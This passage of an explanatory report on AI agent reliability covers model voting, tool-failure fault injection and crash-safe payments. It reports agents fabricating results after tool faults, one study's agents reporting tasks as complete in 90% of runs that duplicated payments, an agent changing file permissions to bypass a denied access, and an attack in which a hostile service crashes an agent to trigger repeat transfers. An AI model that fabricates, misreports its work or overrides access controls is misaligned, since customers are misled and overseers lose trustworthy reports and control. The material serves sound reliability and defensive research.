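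A cleverer way of combining the answers can't escape this limit either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) considers models that are each right with probability *α*, where a statistical model called a Gaussian copula links their errors with the same correlation *ρ* for every pair. Even with infinitely many models and the best possible rule for combining them, the error rate stays at or above

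Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*)/√*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is 80% accurate and *ρ* is 0.5, the limit is about 12%. That is an improvement on 20%, but most of the errors remain.

A company could try to choose models whose errors overlap less. Using different providers isn't enough, because their models also give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried a method that needs no answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to ordinary open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together, adjusting for length and character frequency. Models whose responses compress well together presumably build their text in similar ways.

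They then picked groups of five models that were as different as possible by this measure, and tested them on ten benchmarks with unrelated questions. Under majority voting, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for other groups of equally capable models. The gain is small, and Tieman and Markou suggest that today's models don't differ very much.

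It is unclear whether voting will become more or less useful as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar errors, which suggests that voting will become less useful. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of their stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the stronger ones avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. Their sample didn't include the largest models of its time, so it can't settle the question for the models that companies use now.

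### Several answers from one model

The cheapest way to vote is to ask the same model several times. This helps if the model's errors are random, but not if they are systematic. In the discussion of accuracy, agents A and B were both 80% accurate, but A's errors were systematic and B's were random. A majority vote among five of agent B's runs is right 94% of the time, and the shop can bring that as close to 100% as it likes by adding runs. Agent A stays at 80% however many runs the shop adds, because it repeats the same errors.

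*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* points out that repeated voting generally moves a model's accuracy toward the share of questions on which its most common answer is right. Voting can therefore select the right answer even when most runs are wrong. If a model gives the correct refund in 40% of runs and spreads its other answers over a dozen different amounts, the correct amount still gets the most votes. But if the other 60% of runs all give the same wrong amount, that amount wins the vote. Toloka found that failed runs usually got the same field wrong in the same way, which suggests that the second situation is common.

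### A million steps without an error

The most striking success for voting so far used a single small model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, slightly more than a million. Leading models of the time could reliably solve the puzzle only up to five or six disks, which needs at most 63 moves.

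MAKER splits the task into single moves. For each move, it starts a fresh model call with a prompt that contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so it doesn't fill up with earlier errors or irrelevant text.

The framework also votes on every move, asking the model repeatedly until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. To find the chance that the right answer wins, suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that all wrong votes go to the same answer. This is the worst case, since scattered wrong votes would be easier to beat.

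Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k*. It contains some number *j* of wrong votes and *j* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*^(*j*+*k*) (1 − *p*)^*j*. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and vice versa, gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by *k*. The swapped sequence is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every sequence, so it is also the ratio between the total chances of a wrong and a right outcome. Since one side eventually wins, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). For *s* steps that all have to be right, the probability of success is

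[1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ]^(−*s*).

The table shows what this means for a model that gets 99% of single steps right:

| Required lead *k* | Chance of a wrong result per step | Chance that a million steps are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes an error about 99 times less likely and adds only about one model call per step. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a required lead of four votes (*k* = 4), the framework needs an average of 4.1 valid answers per step.

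Splitting the task this finely matters because voting works only if several calls give the same answer. If each call made 100 moves, only about 37% of calls would get the first 99 right, and the cost would rise roughly 2.7-fold. With 1,000 moves per call, the cost would rise more than 20,000-fold because such long answers would almost never match.

Before counting votes, Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asked again. Most answers had an error rate of around one in a thousand, but beyond about 700 tokens the rate rose to roughly one in ten. Long answers were too rare to affect the average much. Discarding answers had a more important effect on steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been one or two such steps in the whole run, but there were many more when the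 researchers allowed long answers and used software to repair bad formatting. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors. Automatically repairing malformed output is therefore risky for companies, because the bad format may be a sign that the content is wrong too.

The full run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with *k* = 3, and made no errors. Almost all steps needed only a few votes, although one took 18 rounds for no obvious reason. GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost for the task among the proprietary models considered, because more advanced models cost more per call and did not reduce errors enough to offset the higher price.

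A short conventional program can solve Towers of Hanoi perfectly, and the researchers gave MAKER the strategy in every prompt. They acknowledge both points and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan without mistakes, not whether they can find a plan themselves.

### How much business work meets the conditions?

MAKER's calculations depend on three conditions that Towers of Hanoi meets unusually well. Someone must know the steps in advance, the framework must be able to detect whether two answers are the same, and the right answer must be at least as likely as any wrong one at every step.

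Many business processes come close to meeting the first condition. A shop can write down the steps of a refund: an order lookup, a policy check, a calculation, a payment and a ledger entry. A customer dispute that takes an unexpected turn is harder to plan. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models split up tasks themselves and vote on the split, but their promising early results are on multiplying large numbers, which is still far from handling disputes.

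Answers are easy to compare when they are amounts, order numbers or choices from a fixed list. Two emails to a customer will almost never match word for word, so the framework would need another model to judge whether they mean the same thing, and that model can also make mistakes. A practical compromise is to vote on the fields that matter and write the email once from the result. For payments, the framework should collect votes on the proposed payment first and then make only the winning one, so that the customer isn't paid separately by each agent.

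The hardest requirement to verify is that the right answer be the most likely one, and voting can do harm when it isn't. If the model gets partial returns right only 40% of the time and otherwise proposes the order total, voting with *k* = 4 reduces its success rate on those cases to 16% and makes the wrong answer look well supported. One such step is enough to make a workflow fail, however reliable the others are. With Towers of Hanoi, the researchers could measure *p* in advance because they knew the correct move at every step. A shop would need correct answers for a sample of each kind of case, including the rare ones, because the average over all refunds could be high even if *p* were low for one kind.

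MAKER is therefore more useful for routine parts of a workflow, such as copying fields or applying a clearly written rule, than for running a whole agent. For some of these parts, a conventional program would be even cheaper.

### Different models reading the same data

Even models that reason independently will fail together if they all read the same wrong record. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of agents voting on whether to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, although three queries are running on it. If all the agents rely on that service, each has good reason to approve the deletion. An agent that checked the network traffic or the database's own status would have seen the activity.

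He and Yu simulated votes in which two of three reviewers had to approve an unsafe action after one data source had become corrupted:

| Reviewers | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| One model, one shared source | 97.3% |
| Three models, one shared source | 96.8% |
| One model, three separate sources | 6.7% |
| Three models, three separate sources | 6.7% |

The reviewers in this simulation were simple random processes rather than LLMs, and He and Yu programmed them to pass on a corrupted input most of the time. That design produced the large difference, so the percentages don't predict how often a corrupted input would mislead real models. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing this with real models. The simulation also leaves out faults that a shared model would introduce, which is why using three models brings no benefit in the last row.

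He and Yu's underlying argument doesn't depend on the percentages. They count the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough reviewers to get an action approved. If approval takes three votes out of five and one outdated data feed reaches three of the reviewers, that number is one. Adding reviewers while still requiring three votes can't raise it. To raise the number, the company has to change where the reviewers get their information or require more votes.

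Giving reviewers separate sources also makes faults easier to detect. In the simulation, reviewers disagreed in about 91% of cases when they had separate sources, and in about 26% when they shared one. A framework that stops when reviewers disagree would therefore catch many corrupted inputs, but it would not stop when reviewers who all read the same corrupted record unanimously approve it.

Existing safeguards for distributed systems don't solve this problem. Consensus protocols, which keep copies of a database in agreement, can tolerate machines that crash or send false messages, but they don't test whether the agreed decision is right. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a case in which all the reviewers receive the same request to give a service account write access. They follow the voting rules correctly and approve it, although the change breaks a security boundary.

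For refunds, the shop could have one reviewer work from the order record, another from the warehouse's list of returned items and a third from the payment history. It would have to check where each source gets its data, because if the order record and the warehouse list came from the same nightly export, one failed export could corrupt two of the three votes.

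## What do agents do when the tools they depend on fail?

Giving each reviewer a separate data source helps only while those sources respond. Order databases and payment providers have outages, and the outcome then depends on how the framework handles the failed call and how the model responds to the error message. Engineers have good standard methods for handling failed calls. The model's response is less reliable, because agents sometimes report results they never obtained.

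### Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers

Ordinary software has three common defenses against a failing service. A timeout limits how long the caller waits for an answer. A retry repeats the call, usually after a delay that doubles each time. A circuit breaker counts recent failures and, after a set number, rejects further calls without sending them. After a pause, it lets one trial call through and returns to normal if that call succeeds.

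How long a fault lasts determines which defense helps. Suppose the shop's framework waits up to two seconds for an order lookup and makes up to four attempts, with pauses of one, two and four seconds between them. If the order database refuses connections for one second, the second attempt normally succeeds. The model receives no error, and the customer gets a reply one second later than usual.

If the database stops responding for a day, the same settings only waste time. Each lookup spends eight seconds waiting for responses and seven seconds pausing between calls before it fails. A thousand emails would cause 4,000 useless calls and more than four hours of waiting. A circuit breaker that allows one trial call every five minutes would send about 288 calls that day, however many emails arrived. The agent still couldn't process the refunds, but it would find out immediately that the database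 was unavailable.

Intermittent faults fall between these cases. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of failing, all four would fail about once in 600 lookups. Because intermittent failures come in bursts, the real rate would be higher. Longer pauses between attempts help because later attempts are more likely to fall outside the burst.

Retries belong in the framework rather than the model. If the framework tries each request four times and the model responds to the error by requesting the lookup twice more, the database receives 12 calls. Retrying is safe only for calls that change nothing, because a payment that returned an error may already have gone through. *Atomix* (2026) includes this case in its tests. None of the three defenses detects a wrong answer that arrives promptly.

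### Injecting faults into tool calls

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults in a test to see how a system responds. For an agent, a convenient place to do this is the tool-call boundary. The tester puts a small program between the framework and the tool. This program passes each response on unchanged, or delays, alters, replaces or suppresses it. The agent and the tool don't need to be changed.

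In an early experiment, *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) tested how agents built on three OpenAI models handled tool failures in five simple tasks. Slow tools did no harm in any of 45 runs. When a tool never responded, 28 of 45 runs hit the test's 60-second limit, and the agents that still got the right answer had never called the blocked tool. Agents mostly ignored obviously garbled results, but when a tool's result was slightly wrong, they confidently gave a wrong answer in more than half of the runs.

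Iannillo chose those faults by hand. For their later tool, MCP-Injector, Iannillo and colleagues tried to find out which faults MCP tools really have. They collected bug reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers, and had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussion threads. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 threads and agreed closely with each other. About 14,800 threads described a failure, and the researchers used 13,824 of these to set the mix of injected faults:

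| Property | Share of the fault profile |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 91.3% |
| Intermittent | 8.0% |
| Transient | 0.75% |
| Explicit error message | 71.2% |
| Wrong or malformed content without an error message | 19.1% |
| Late response or none | 9.7% |

The first three rows classify the faults by persistence and the last three by form. The profile almost certainly exaggerates permanent faults, because few people file a bug report about a connection that dropped once. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call it a stress profile. It describes the kinds of failure people report, not how often tools fail in operation.

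The experiment used 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each combination ran three times without the fault injector, three times with it idle and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. The idle injector had no clear effect on scores, so the injector itself probably did not cause the damage.

Injected faults lowered the average task score, as rated by an LLM judge, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still completed 93% of their runs, compared with 98% without them. Most of the drop in score came from runs that ended normally but gave a poor answer, so a company that monitored only crashes and timeouts would have noticed very little.

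Under faults, the larger model did not retain a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. It also completed slightly fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%), although that difference could be chance. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is stronger than the evidence, because the confidence interval for the effect of size includes a modest advantage for either model and the test covered just two sizes from one family. The researchers think the framework's error handling matters more than the model, but they call the evidence for that only suggestive.

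Iannillo and colleagues report that agents treated every failure as potentially transient. In the reasoning they examined, from the larger model in one framework, the model typically guessed that it had used the wrong parameters and tried a variation. It never identified the tool as permanently unavailable. One run called the same failing tool 12 times in a row, but such loops were uncommon. After a fault, agents called a different tool 57% of the time, stopped calling tools 22% of the time and repeated the failed tool 21% of the time. Their more general weakness was that they didn't diagnose the fault before choosing a response.

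### Why did another study find almost no harm?

These results seem to contradict *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which Rabanser and colleagues injected faults and most of the 15 models kept nearly all their accuracy. Gupta (2026) also found agents fairly robust in *ReliabilityBench*, a benchmark covering scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Its software checks whether the final state of the data is right.

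| Study | Models | Injected faults | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 15 commercial models | mostly timeouts and server errors, which often cleared on a retry | accuracy relative to normal | close to 1 for most models |
| Gupta | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | timeouts, rate limits, incomplete and outdated data | final state of the data | 96% of runs correct |
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B | almost all permanent | score from an LLM judge | down by 60% |

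The choice of models explains some of the difference but probably not most of it, because even the least accurate agent in Rabanser and colleagues' study lost almost no accuracy under faults.

How long the faults lasted is a more likely explanation. Rabanser and colleagues' test software retried failed calls itself, which was the right response there, so few faults would have reached the agent. With MCP-Injector, 99.5% of the faults that occurred were permanent. These usually began with the first tool call and affected every later one, so retrying was useless.

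Gupta's results fit this explanation. 98.75% of runs succeeded when timeouts were the only fault, compared with 93.75% when the only fault was rate limits, where a service rejects calls because the client has sent too many. Gupta reports that agents tended to abandon the task after a rate limit, whereas a framework that retries after increasing delays would have waited and retried for them. But each figure comes from 80 runs, so the gap is 79 successes against 75, which is too small to rank the two faults. Gupta also found that simple agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and agents with an added self-reflection step from 35 of 52, but these samples are also too small to rank the two designs.

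The kind of fault matters, as well as how long it lasts. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations passed an average of 92% of tests in which a tool failed to execute properly, but only 48% of those in which it returned poor data. Rabanser and colleagues mostly injected execution failures.

Scoring can penalize an agent for reporting a tool failure. In one run with MCP-Injector, the agent told the user that it couldn't query the map service and offered to try something else. The judge gave it zero on every measure. In another run, the tool for finding conferences had failed, and the agent answered a question about upcoming AI conferences from memory. It scored 9.4 out of 10. A shop would want its refund agent to report the failure rather than answer from memory.

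Current agents cope well with brief interruptions, especially when software retries failed calls for them, but much worse when a tool stays broken or returns bad data. The studies' results are compatible, but no study has varied the models, the faults and the scoring one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes to the differences between their results.

### When the task can't be finished

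During a day-long outage of the order system, no agent can correctly process a refund that depends on the order record. Success rate is a poor measure here, because every agent that behaves properly scores zero. A better measure is whether the agent reports that it could not check the order. The customer's email may well mention an order number and a price of €90, which is enough for a model to write a convincing confirmation without checking the order.

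In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected nine types of fault into 30 tasks with known answers, using a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server. Temporary faults cleared on half of the retries, and persistent ones never did. An LLM compared each final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value. In the remaining failures, the agent reported a problem or gave no result.

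| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Reported failure or no result | Fabricated share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

The last column follows from the two before it. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered about equally often, but Haiku's failures were more dangerous because half of them looked like successes. The definition of fabrication also covers ordinary mistakes in arithmetic or reasoning, so the faults may not have caused every fabricated answer.

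Fabrication rates depended more on the type of fault than on the choice of model. When the system denied access to a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15% of runs and reported failure or gave no result in 78%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated an answer in 38% of runs. In one such run, the agent received half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

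Kaynar and colleagues found that when a persistent fault produced a visible error, agents that retried the call more often were less likely to fabricate an answer. Those that retried at least three times fabricated in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that retried once or never. When the tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. They accepted the data when it first arrived and built on it, which the researchers call silent ingestion.

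Agents can have the same problem with the model's own output. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool that injects faults into the connection between an agent and its model provider. Cutting a response off at 30% of its length did the most damage, because the fragment passed through the system as if it were complete. Crashes and timeouts did less harm because agents noticed them and tried again. In the project's published figures for four multi-agent systems, a fixed pipeline always suffers most, but the order of the other three changes with the model. This contradicts the project's claim that the four systems rank the same in robustness whichever model they use.

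### Reducing fabrication

Kaynar and colleagues found that instructing the agent never to state a value it didn't get from a tool lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but didn't reduce it when data was partial. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no cue to apply the instruction. Removing the model's written reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6%.

Changing what the tool returns is more promising. A separate experiment varied only the tool's response, keeping the tasks and the point of failure fixed. When the tool returned a misleading fragment, 35% of runs ended in fabrication and 42% in a correct answer. When it explicitly stated that the data was unavailable, 16% ended in fabrication and 60% in a correct answer. So a tool that can detect that its result is incomplete should return an error instead of the fragment. The shop's warehouse system could send the expected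 number of records with each list of returned items, and the framework could reject any list with fewer.

Kaynar and colleagues also propose a monitor that combines ordinary code with a second, stronger LLM. Once an error has appeared, this LLM reviews each step and can tell the agent to stop retrying or to look elsewhere. It should suggest one or two retries after a timeout, no retries when access is denied, and a search for the right name when a file is missing.

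The code then checks that the final answer's main values appear in the tool outputs, and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent received. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. Another LLM call checks whether the answer addresses the original question. An earlier version only asked an LLM whether each answer was fabricated, and rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

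With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Because the monitoring model was stronger than any of the agents, some of the gain may come from better advice rather than from checking. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 steps. Claude Haiku gave fewer correct answers with the monitor than without it.

The monitor was weakest against partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It activates after an error, but a truncated result doesn't produce one, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. Recalculation can't reveal the missing rows either, because if the agent received only half the rows, the recalculated sum still matches the data it has. Detecting the gap requires an independent count of the rows.

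More persistent agents bring a different risk, because they may bypass access controls. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after being denied access rose from 10% to 82%. Kaynar and colleagues count these runs as recoveries, but in a company they would be policy violations if the denial was deliberate.

### When is a fault-injection test good evidence?

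When an agent in a test repeats a false value from a tool, it may have ignored evidence that the value was wrong, or it may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases in 1,191 runs with injected faults, using the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench.

In one test, an agent tries to change a flight reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. In the main set of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report in 101, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. Only 17 of those 101 agents had seen the unchanged reservation before they first relied on the report, and so disregarded contrary evidence. Another 27 saw it only afterward, and 57 never looked.

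Going by the published figures, agents that saw the unchanged reservation first went on to rely on the false report in 17 of 57 runs. Agents that saw the reservation too late or not at all relied on the report in all 84. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of its 30. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged rereading, the number of agents misled rose from 76 to all 115 in a matched comparison. The refund agent's framework could therefore reread the ledger after every update and put the result in the prompt, so that this step doesn't depend on the model's habits.

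He and colleagues also advise against using the word "recovery" for different outcomes: avoiding the error, withdrawing a false statement later, and repairing its effects. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late, 26 no longer stood by the false report at the end, but this result does not show whether they repaired any harm the report had already done.

A test can also be weak evidence because the fault never reached the agent. Iannillo and colleagues assigned faults to 450 runs, but no fault occurred in 55 of them, often because the agent made no tool call. Without those 55 runs, the drop in task score is 67% rather than 60%.

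Tests of how agents handle broken tools need a carefully chosen pass criterion. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) reports that a customer-service agent passed every test in which a tool was broken. To pass, the agent had to attempt the call, avoid crashing and give a substantial reply that didn't expose the raw error message. By design, the criterion doesn't cover whether the reply is true, so an agent that falsely announced a refund could have passed.

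AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault-injection experiments at least monthly, with written criteria for fallback, acceptable degradation and recovery time. The shop could start by blocking the order database in a test system, first for a second and then for a simulated day. After the short interruption, every refund should be correct. During the long one, the agent should make no payments that require an order lookup, tell customers that it couldn't check their orders, and leave every case in a queue that staff can see. In a third test, the database should respond promptly but leave out half of each order, since timeouts, retries and circuit breakers wouldn't detect the missing data.

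## How can an interrupted agent recover without repeating or abandoning its work?

Retrying a failed order lookup is harmless, but retrying a payment may not be. Suppose the refund agent has correctly decided to refund €45 for one returned lamp. The payment provider sends the money, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. After 30 seconds, the framework stops waiting and reports a timeout to the model.

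### Why a timeout proves nothing

The request may have got lost on the way to the provider, the reply may have got lost on the way back, or the request may still be waiting in the provider's queue. All three produce the same timeout, and no single response suits them all:

| Response | Request lost | Reply lost | Request still in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | customer gets €45, as intended | customer gets €90 | customer gets €90 |
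| Give up | customer gets nothing | customer gets €45, but the shop has no record of it | customer gets €45 later, but the shop has no record of it |
| Compensate by charging €45 | customer loses €45 | customer ends up with nothing | customer ends up with nothing |

A batch call can also fail after completing only part of its work. If the shop refunds 20 customers in one call and the call times out after ten refunds, repeating it refunds those ten customers twice, and giving up leaves the other ten without refunds.

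The agent does better if it asks the provider for a list of recent refunds and pays again only if this one is missing. This prevents a second payment when only the reply was lost, because the refund is already on the list. But if the first request is still in the queue, the list won't show the refund, so the agent pays again and both requests go through.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't solve this. A payment request may be lost, or the provider may carry it out after a delay. Until the delay ends, every query gives the same answer in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart. To complete the task in the first case, the agent has to pay again eventually, say within ten minutes. It will then also pay again in the second case if the delay is longer than ten minutes plus the time the list takes to show new entries. Waiting longer than the provider's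 maximum processing time would avoid this, but few providers document one.

### Idempotency keys

A better solution is for the provider to support idempotency keys, which are identifiers that the caller attaches to requests. The provider stores each key with the result of its request, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without moving any money. The framework can then resend the request until it gets an answer, without paying the customer twice. The payment company Stripe returns an error if a repeated key comes with different details, so a retry that changed €45 to €90 would fail visibly.

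Some operations don't need a key because they are already idempotent. Setting an order's status to "refunded" five times has the same effect as doing it once, but adding a €45 payment five times does not.

Li tested nine models in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Across 25,930 runs, the scoring software compared what the agent was supposed to do with a record of every action that took effect. Only two of the eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat accepted a key in the standard sandbox, but all eleven did in a second version. The table shows how often four of the models duplicated an action. The recovery software in the last column attaches keys automatically and checks before it allows a retry.

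| Fault | Few tools accept keys | All tools accept keys | All accept keys, with recovery software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after success | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| False error message after success | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Batch half finished | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Request delayed | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Request delivered twice by the network | 74% | 7% | 0% |

A better model helps with some of these faults. In the standard sandbox, the six strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs where a reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. When the request was merely delayed, they duplicated an action in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

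Waiting before retrying rarely helped. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then retried produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using lists that take two or three minutes to show new entries, and the wait failed because they counted that time from the timeout instead of from the later moment when the request went through. Agents duplicated actions less often when they had no way to check (13%) than when they had one (28% to 31%), because those that could not check usually asked the simulated human operator.

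Li also tried making the recovery software wait before checking. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour completed every action exactly once in 84% of runs, and runs took 50 minutes on average. Using keys and the recovery software together did so in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half.

Two safeguards did harm. One was a common setting that silently repeats failed calls up to three times. It cut the share of runs in which every action took effect exactly once from 72% to 50%. The other was a notice telling the model that the recovery software would check before any retry. With that software running in the standard sandbox, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate on delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%. The check couldn't detect requests still in the queue.

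The shop can't rely on the agent to report the problem, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

### Checkpoints and replay

The agents in those tests kept running after the fault. If the framework itself crashes, the agent also loses its prompt, and with it its record of what it has done, unless the framework saved a checkpoint.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how frameworks differ in what they save and what they repeat. LangGraph saves the conversation and intermediate results after each round of steps. When it resumes, it reruns everything after the chosen checkpoint, including model and tool calls. CrewAI by default saves whenever a task finishes, and it skips finished tasks when it resumes. With either framework, if a crash occurs after a payment but before the next save, the restored agent has no record of the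 payment and may pay again. Wu and colleagues demonstrated such a double payment in LangGraph.

Restoring a checkpoint can also combine parts of the system's state that never existed together. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a coding agent removes malware from a repository, scans the clean files and records that they passed. If recovery then restores the old files but keeps the agent's newer notes, the agent may release the infected version as verified. Some coding tools make this mistake easy by letting users restore the files and the task history separately.

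A durable execution framework reduces repeated work by logging each step's result as soon as the step finishes. After a crash, it runs the workflow's code again from the start but reuses the logged results. In the refund workflow, it would read the results of the order lookup and the policy check from the log and continue with the first step that has no entry. This works only if the code makes the same requests in the same order each time. Engineers can write ordinary workflow code that way, but a model may produce different output on the second run, so the framework has to log and reuse the model's output too.

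A replay will still repeat a payment if the framework crashes after the provider pays but before logging the result, because the log has no entry for the payment. An idempotency key prevents the double payment, but only if both requests carry the same key.

### What changes when a model writes the request

A conventional program can compute the key from the request's content, for example with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same request then always gets the same key. With an agent, this can go wrong as follows:

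1. The model proposes a €45 refund for order 1182 with the note "one lamp returned". The framework computes a key from this request and sends both.
2. The provider pays €45 and stores the key.
3. The framework crashes and restores a checkpoint from before the model's decision.
4. The model reads the same email again and proposes the same refund, this time with the note "customer sent back one of two lamps".
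5. The new wording produces a new key. The provider has no record of it and pays another €45.

Both proposals are correct, and each payment looks legitimate in the provider's records. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably prevent the change in wording.

The key has to identify the decision to refund this particular return, and the text of the request doesn't reliably do that. The framework could ignore the wording by computing the key from the order number and the amount alone, but the key would still change if the model proposed €90 the second time. And if the customer returned the other lamp a week later, that refund would have the same key, so the provider would treat it as a repeat and not pay it.

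*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) shows how someone could exploit this weakness. An agent transfers $500 to a payee named Bob, using a reference number it generates so that the bank can recognize duplicates. It then calls a confirmation service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed response that crashes the agent, and the framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent repeats the transfer with a new reference number, so the bank pays Bob another $500. Each further crash could produce another payment.

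A test of duplicate transfers used Anthropic's Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. This result was to be expected, because randomly generated reference numbers practically never repeat. The test doesn't measure how often rewording alone defeats a key that software computes from the content.

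In Li's tests, agents that sent a key and then retried a delayed request changed the key in only two of 434 cases, once by adding "-retry1" to it. The difference probably arises because those agents still had the first request in their prompt and could copy the key, whereas an agent restored to an earlier point no longer has that text.

### Recording the decision before acting

The framework can avoid the problem by saving the model's decision before acting on it. When the model proposes the refund, the framework generates a key and saves it with the exact request in an entry under the return number, marked as pending. It contacts the provider only after saving this entry. When the reply arrives, the framework saves the result and marks the entry as complete.

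After a restart, the framework reads these entries before it queries the model. If an entry is complete, the framework gives the model the saved result. If it is pending, the framework either resends the saved request with the saved key or uses the key to check the request's status with the provider, so the model doesn't write the request again. A crash before the save does no harm because no request has been sent. A crash after the save leaves a pending entry, and the framework can safely resend its request as long as the provider still has the key on record.

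Zheng and colleagues propose a more flexible variant. A program between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible call. After a restart, a second LLM would compare each new call with the log. If the new call meant the same thing as a logged one, the agent would get the earlier response. If the call differed, for example in its recipient, the program would block it until someone explicitly approved a new branch of work. People could then rewind an agent to try something different. The researchers had not yet built the system, and the second LLM could misjudge whether two calls match.

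Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much each part of such a system contributes. The full version records each action before sending it, uses keys that the receiving system honors, and queries that system after a crash to find out what happened. Xu compared it with three simpler versions and with versions that each lacked one part. The tests injected ten kinds of fault in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The receiving system was a local database that could add alerts, update tickets and change the status of cases.

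In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full version never repeated an action, while each of the simpler versions repeated actions in 117 trials. Some of these repeats would have been harmless, because updating a ticket twice with the same text has the same result as updating it once. In a supplementary test with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions never repeated a change of case status, because the database accepted a change only if the case had the expected previous status. A shop can get the same protection by allowing a change to "refunded" only from "approved".

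When Xu removed only the query after a crash, the system still never repeated an action. But in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action had taken effect, the system could not tell whether it had. In the shop's case, nobody would be paid twice, but staff still couldn't tell the customer whether the money was on its way. When Xu instead removed the advance record and related functions, the system recovered in 200 of 300 trials, while the full version recovered in all 300.

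On Linux, these precautions slowed the system from 319 operations per second in the simplest version to 42 in the full version. That would hardly matter for refunds, where each model call takes far longer. A bigger concern is that the full version does not mark an action as complete until it has saved evidence of it. When the disk write for that evidence failed, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

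Xu's trials did not test the central problem with agents, which is that a model may reword a request after a crash. All of the trials reused 96 model outputs recorded beforehand from 24 cases. The system's keys depend partly on the request's content, so a reworded request would get a new key. It is still unknown whether the advance record would then stop the duplicate.

### When the outcome stays unknown

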